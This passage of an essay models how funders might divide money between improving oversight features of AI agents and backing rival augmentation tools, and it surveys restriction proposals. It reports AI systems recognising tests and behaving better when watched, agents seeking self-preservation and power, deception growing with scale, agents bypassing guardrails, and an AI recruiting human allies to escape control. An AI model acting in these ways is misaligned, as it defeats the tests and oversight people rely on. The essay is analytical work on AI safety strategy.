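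Both strategies need people who understand AI models and how people work with them. A researcher who spends a year improving approval screens cannot spend the same year on an augmentation tool. How much money or staff one strategy takes from the other is unknown, because that depends on what funders and researchers would have done otherwise.

Much of the work is hard to assign to one strategy. Thinking Machines' grants cover both real-time collaboration and steering agents. Funding LawZero's predictor could also help either strategy, since scientists could use the predictor directly to form hypotheses.

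Total funding could also grow. Simpson and colleagues cite a study of civil rights funding between 1957 and 1970 among the correlational evidence that radical groups can help moderate ones. But they warn that the causation in such evidence may run the other way, since groups sometimes turn to radical tactics because moderates are already attracting more support. The study is therefore weak evidence that funding augmentation tools would increase funding for safer agents.

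Public attention is probably growing too, since 74% of the voters in the AI Policy Institute survey expected AI to become a more important political issue. But the survey's main choices were bans, standards and no rules, which left out AI designed to keep people doing the work. 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The question did not specify how the switch would work, so an agent maker could satisfy many of those voters with a stop button that people might not be able to press in time.

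Funders would not need a large study to start measuring how much the two strategies compete for money and staff. They could ask applicants what they would work on without the grant, check what rejected applicants go on to do, and record which projects new staff left. If most people hired to build augmentation tools would otherwise have been improving agents, the two strategies compete directly. If most would have worked on something unrelated to human control, a funder can support one strategy without taking much from the other.

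## How to divide effort between the two strategies

A funder with modest means or a builder with a small team cannot pursue every promising idea for keeping AI under human direction. A simple model can help them compare shaping with contesting. Nobody has measured most of the numbers it needs, so those below are illustrative.

### Two grants of the same size

Suppose a funder looks five years ahead and expects AI agents to do 100 units of harm in that time. A shaping grant brings forward an oversight feature that agent makers would eventually have added anyway. Its value is

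expected harm × share of agent use reached × fraction of harm prevented × share of the period gained.

If the feature reaches 60% of agent use, prevents 30% of the harm there and arrives a year early (a fifth of the period), the grant is worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 3.6.

A contesting grant makes a rival design, such as an augmentation tool, more likely to succeed. Its value is

expected harm × share of use the rival would take × reduction in harm there × added chance of success.

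If a successful rival would take 30% of use and cut the harm there by 80%, and the grant raises the rival's chance of success by 2 percentage points, the grant's expected benefit is 100 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.48. To match shaping, the grant would have to raise that chance by 15 points, which is a lot to expect of one small grant when a rival needs so much else to displace a dominant design.

Expected harm appears in both formulas, so people who disagree about how dangerous agents are can still agree on how to split the money. They are more likely to disagree about the fraction of harm that features prevent. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of dangerous commands and its human testers blocked 13.6%, but neither was checking for errors like the furniture workshop's invented £60 discount. If features prevent only 5% of all harm, shaping is worth 0.6, and contesting has to add 2.5 points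 to match it.

The value of shaping depends just as much on timing. If the makers would have added the feature only a month later without the grant, shaping is worth 0.3, less than contesting. With the other numbers unchanged, the grant has to bring the feature forward by about seven weeks to be the better choice. Grants for shaping therefore do the most good when they fund features that makers have little commercial reason to add, such as plan approvals that make people stop and think.

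The contesting formula also overstates the grant's value, because it counts the rival's benefits from the first day. If the rival needs half the period to win its customers, the grant is worth only 0.24. The added 2 points are the least certain number. A funder who enters 2 when the true figure is 0.2 overestimates the grant's value tenfold and may never discover the error.

### Effects on the other strategy

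The model leaves out any effect a grant has on the other strategy. But a rival that fails may still push agent makers to improve. If the contesting grant has a 10% chance of bringing the same oversight feature forward by a year, that adds 0.36 to the grant's value, raising it to 0.84.

Shaping can also hurt the rival by satisfying customers who might have switched. If it lowers the rival's chance of success by 1 percentage point, the net value of shaping falls by 0.24. That hardly matters when shaping is worth 3.6, but it is 40% of the value when features are weak and shaping is worth 0.6.

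### Keeping a rival ready

A working rival is also useful as insurance. Even if few people use it now, others could switch to it if agents prove much worse than expected. Economists call this option value, the benefit of being able to choose later, when more is known.

Suppose there are two possible futures, one good and one bad, whose average harm is still 100. In the bad one, oversight features stop working and people want an alternative, so having one ready adds much more to its chance of success than it would in the good one.

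| | Agents stay manageable (90% likely) | Agents prove far worse (10% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 50 | 550 |
| Fraction of harm features prevent | 30% | 0% |
| Chance of success the grant adds to the rival | 2 points | 20 points |
| Value of shaping | 1.8 | 0 |
| Value of contesting | 0.24 | 26.4 |

Shaping has an expected value of about 1.6 and contesting about 2.9, but nearly all of contesting's value comes from a future that probably won't happen.

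Keeping a rival ready loses its value if nobody notices the problem in time, if the rival's developers have given up by then, or if the bad future begins with an irreversible disaster. The case for doing so is therefore strongest when agents would disappoint people gradually, for example through accounts that need more and more correction. A funder could preserve the option fairly cheaply by maintaining one good augmentation tool with a few dozen regular users, who would reveal its faults before anyone needed it urgently.

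### When more money does less

The first grant to a strategy usually does more good than the tenth. In June 2025, LawZero had 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By September 2026, it had secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments (Riehl, 2026). A $1 million gift would have been about 3% of the early funding, but is only about 0.5% of the government money. The early donors may have helped attract the governments, though Canada also wanted its own AI capacity and might have backed LawZero anyway.

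Suppose each further grant to a strategy does half as much good as the one before. Shaping grants are then worth 3.6, 1.8, 0.9, 0.45 and so on, while contesting grants are worth 0.48, 0.24 and so on. A funder who always picks the most valuable grant left would put the first three grants into shaping. Out of ten grants, six would go to shaping and four to contesting, even though the best shaping grant is worth 7.5 times the best contesting grant.

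Halving may not suit a rival product, however. An augmentation tool with half the money it needs to launch may win no customers, and in the lock-in model a small following can disappear. A funder would probably do better to fund one finished tool in one market, such as disputed payments, than four unfinished ones.

### Where the car comparison fails

The history of car safety is encouraging about shaping, but AI differs from cars in at least three ways that affect the estimates.

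Car deaths happened one at a time, so regulators could learn from the records which safety features worked, and the country survived to use that knowledge. An AI failure might not allow that. When the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). In November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

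If the risk of a takeover were 10% a year for five years, the chance of avoiding one throughout would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. Cutting the risk to 5% a year would raise that chance to 77%. Crash researchers could learn from crashes that had already happened, but people trying to reduce the risk of a takeover would have to rely on tests and smaller incidents, which may or may not resemble a real takeover.

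Most harm from agents is more ordinary than this. Deleted orders and wrong ledger entries happen one at a time, so the car comparison still works fairly well for them if somebody counts them. A funder could run the model twice, once for everyday accidents and once for irreversible disasters, because the same feature may prevent very different shares of each.

Agent makers can update their products within weeks, while safer cars spread only as drivers replace old ones. Fast updates increase the share of use that a feature reaches, but they can spread a mistake just as quickly and may reduce the time a funder can save. An agent tested in January may also be running on a different model by spring, whereas a seat belt that worked in a 1974 car still worked in that car years later.

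The most awkward difference is that a car doesn't respond to being tested unless someone programs it to, as Volkswagen's engineers did with diesel cars that recognised emissions tests. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In a lecture reported by Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said that "AI systems, when tested, can become aware that they are being tested," and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

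An agent might try something harmful in 1% of tasks when it believes nobody is testing it, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognised four tests in five, testers would measure a rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate. Anthropic's experiment avoided this problem because the researchers wrote the dangerous commands themselves. For the same reason, the 89% is weak evidence about an agent that chooses its own moment and disguises what it is doing.

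Christiano also warned that an AI system trying to escape control could recruit human allies or set people with conflicting goals against each other. Car companies fought regulation for decades, but with AI, the product itself could also resist control.

### Shape, because agents are coming anyway

Much of the disagreement about what to do comes from different guesses about the numbers in the model. Some people assume that agents will spread. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), for example, accepts that agents could bring fraud, collusion and cascading failures, but cites rapid progress and massive investment to conclude that the question is no longer quite whether to build them. It asks instead whether large platforms should be able to keep other people's agents out. It argues that agents should stay within the authority their users delegate, prove who they are,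 and have a duty to act in their users' interests.

Investment on this scale makes it likely that agents will spread, but not that they will take every market. The argument also weakens the case for funding oversight features, because if commercial pressure will produce good features as surely as it produces agents, a grant can't bring them forward by much. The case for funding is strongest for features that customers need but won't ask for.

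People who favor adding safety features to dominant agents should reconsider if tests show that the features prevent close to 5% of harm, or if makers add them just as quickly without outside help.

Christiano has become much more alarmed since 2023, when he thought that agents built from readable steps were comparatively safe and that companies would improve them anyway. Constantin reports him now saying of the AI companies' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now". He wants people to be able to slow or stop AI development, and neither strategy gives them that ability. He hasn't become a supporter of augmentation tools.

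### Contest, because features will fail

Yoshua Bengio of LawZero expects oversight to become harder as agents become more capable. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that people cannot write down everything they want an agent to avoid, and that a more capable agent is better at finding the omissions. They also argue that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running and gain power, since both help it reach the goal. They cite experiments in which AI systems became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power.

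"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" argues that Scientist AI's training has a single best solution, so more computing power should bring it closer to honest probabilities. Because the possible harm from AI agents is extreme and its likelihood unknown, the paper also invokes the precautionary principle, which scientists have applied to risky virus research and to proposals for altering the climate.

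The weak point in the case for a rival design is its assumption that oversight won't keep up. An automated reviewer is an AI model too, and can improve along with the agent it checks. The most useful evidence would be how often reviewers catch agents that are trying to get past them, measured over several generations of models. A steady or rising catch rate would give Bengio and colleagues less reason to prefer a rival, while a rate that fell with each generation would force people who favour shaping to lower their estimate of how much harm safety features prevent.

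Bengio and colleagues' proposal depends only partly on replacing agents. They suggest using Scientist AI to help human scientists, which is the only use that clearly competes with agents. They also suggest using it to block harmful actions by agents that others build despite the risks, and to help researchers develop more capable AI safely.

Other supporters of rival designs, such as Thinking Machines and Geoffrey Litt, would be less impressed by a good catch rate because they want people to take part in the work and see more of it. Even with a perfect reviewer, the workshop's bookkeeper would still have nothing to do. To change their minds, someone would have to show that people working closely with AI both got worse results than agents did and failed to keep their skills.

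### Do both, but in what order?

*AI Safety* (2026) describes Scientist AI and wider safety controls as complementary. In its example, when an agent proposes installing a software patch, Scientist AI's predictor can forecast what the patch would do, while independent checks and operational controls cover the rest of the system. This combines the two strategies by putting the rival design inside the agent, so it helps people who fear hidden goals more than people who want to keep doing the work themselves.

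A funder can also pursue the strategies one after the other. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that people may be able to influence the order in which AI changes the world, and that early changes affect how well people handle later ones. It suggests that it might be good to have AI that improves people's understanding and decisions before extremely capable agents arrive. Forethought is writing about society as a whole, but augmentation tools could serve the same purpose on a smaller scale.

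It also argues that people today have an advantage in working on early changes, because nobody can do that work later. Later problems will probably attract more people, and AI systems may eventually do so much of the research that today's work on those problems will hardly matter.

Lock-in is another reason to contest early. In the earlier example with identical buyers, the gap a backer had to cover grew from 6 to 15 as the dominant design gained users. Shaping doesn't become more expensive in the same way, because a maker can send a new feature to its existing users at any time. This suggests backing rivals now in markets where agents are still winning their first customers, such as bookkeeping, and concentrating on oversight features in coding, where agents are well established.

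The plan assumes there is time to carry out its steps in order. If AI starts improving itself rapidly before it has changed much else, Forethought thinks it would be especially important to prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps worth preparing for a coordinated slowdown. In that case, an augmentation tool that needed five years to win its market would arrive too late. The case for this order therefore depends on how quickly agents are improving, and METR's finding that their time horizons double about every 3.6 months is a reason to doubt that there is enough time.

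### Restrict highly autonomous agents

Some people would rather rule out the most autonomous agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls. At the first level, the model only produces an output. At the second it chooses between paths, at the third it picks which tools to use and how, and at the fourth it decides what to do next and when to stop. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code beyond limits that people have set. The workshop's agent belongs at the fourth level if it can use only the ledger functions its maker provides, and at the fifth if it writes its own program to get into the bank's system.

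The paper examines how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. Risks to safety, security and privacy grow, partly because an agent that can write any code can also bypass its guardrails. Helpfulness and efficiency may improve, but errors can build up over many steps. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

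"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" describes how American computers wrongly reported in 1980 that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews prepared for war before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. This is a strong argument for human control over decisions that could kill millions, but a much weaker one for human control over bank reconciliation. The paper doesn't estimate how large the benefits and harms are, so "no clear benefit" is a judgement that better evidence could overturn. It calls for, among other things, a way to verify that an agent cannot override its limits. An agent that passed a convincing test of this would fall outside the paper's definition of full autonomy.

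Mitchell and Ghosh have since turned to improving oversight of the agents that people already use. In their 2026 paper with Passi, they ask developers to treat the needs of human overseers as just as important as the agent's abilities. Opposing the most autonomous agents is consistent with trying to make the others safer.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre goes further, calling in *Close the Gates* for hard national and international limits to prevent superhuman general-purpose AI. On his website, Keep The Future Human, he objects to systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and recommends "Tool AI" that people can control. He proposes tracking and capping the computing power that AI systems use, and making developers of highly autonomous general systems strictly liable for harm, so that victims would not have to prove negligence.

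Aguirre bases his own argument on option value. If people limit AI now, they can still decide to go further later, but they may be unable to reverse a loss of control. Under his proposal, an international agency could raise the computing limit if safety reached roughly "the level of provable safety guarantees". LawZero's theorem, for example, would not meet this high standard while its main assumptions remain untested.

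Legislators have taken up part of this programme. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, September 2026) reported bills in the United States and Britain. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Developers would then need approval before releasing advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti thought the bill unlikely to pass the then Republican-controlled Congress, and it would also need the signature of President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight.

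The bill mainly targets capability rather than autonomy, so it might not affect the workshop's bookkeeping agent. Europe's AI Act covers some agents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that it suits them poorly because legislators designed it for conventional AI. The paper also criticises the Act's reliance on industry to regulate itself.

The model can give a rough value for campaigning for a law that would halve the harm from all agent use. Each percentage point that a funder adds to the law's chance of passing is worth 0.5, about the same as the contesting grant. A funder would have to add 7.2 points to match shaping. Unlike a safer product, a law also applies to people who would never choose one, though criminals may ignore it.

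Organisations can also restrict agents without waiting for legislators. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined the AI policies of popular open-source software projects and found that many accept AI-assisted contributions but forbid autonomous agents. The widely used Python library Requests, for example, bans "unsupervised agentic tools". These rules resemble the Dutch decision to keep fast traffic off particular streets, because they reserve some work for people and allow agents elsewhere. They may not last, since at least one project has already dropped its ban on AI-generated contributions and written instructions for agents instead. But a small organisation could help a project write a rule like this in an afternoon, then compare the quality of contributions before and after.
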